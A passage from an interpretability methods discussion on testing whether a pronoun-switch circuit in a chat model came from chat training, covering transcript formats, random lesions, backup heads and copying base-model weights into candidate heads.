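All three would support the claim that the circuit is specific to dialogue in the chat model, but only the last would also support the claim that chat training produced it.

The transcript format is better for comparing the base and chat models, because the base model may have had little or no training on the special markers. When Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on Llama, they had to replace several template tokens with ordinary ones because the template tokens' embeddings (the model's initial vector for each token) were very different from those of other tokens. The base model may also score too close to chance on the chat items to give a usable damage score.

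Random lesions are also necessary in both models. Roll and colleagues found far fewer symptoms after lesions in instruction-tuned models than in base models, so a circuit with equal damage scores in the two models may not be equally important in both. The two models may also have different backup heads, so the researcher should search for backups again in the base model before concluding from a low damage score there that the circuit was unused.

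Copying weights, as Gupta and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't remove anything. The researcher would copy the base model's weights for the candidate heads into the chat model and score the pronoun switch again. If the score falls, chat training changed those heads in a way that affects the switch. If it stays the same, the heads could already play their role in the switch before chat training, at least when they receive the chat model's inputs, and any difference in score between the two checkpoints must come from elsewhere in the model.
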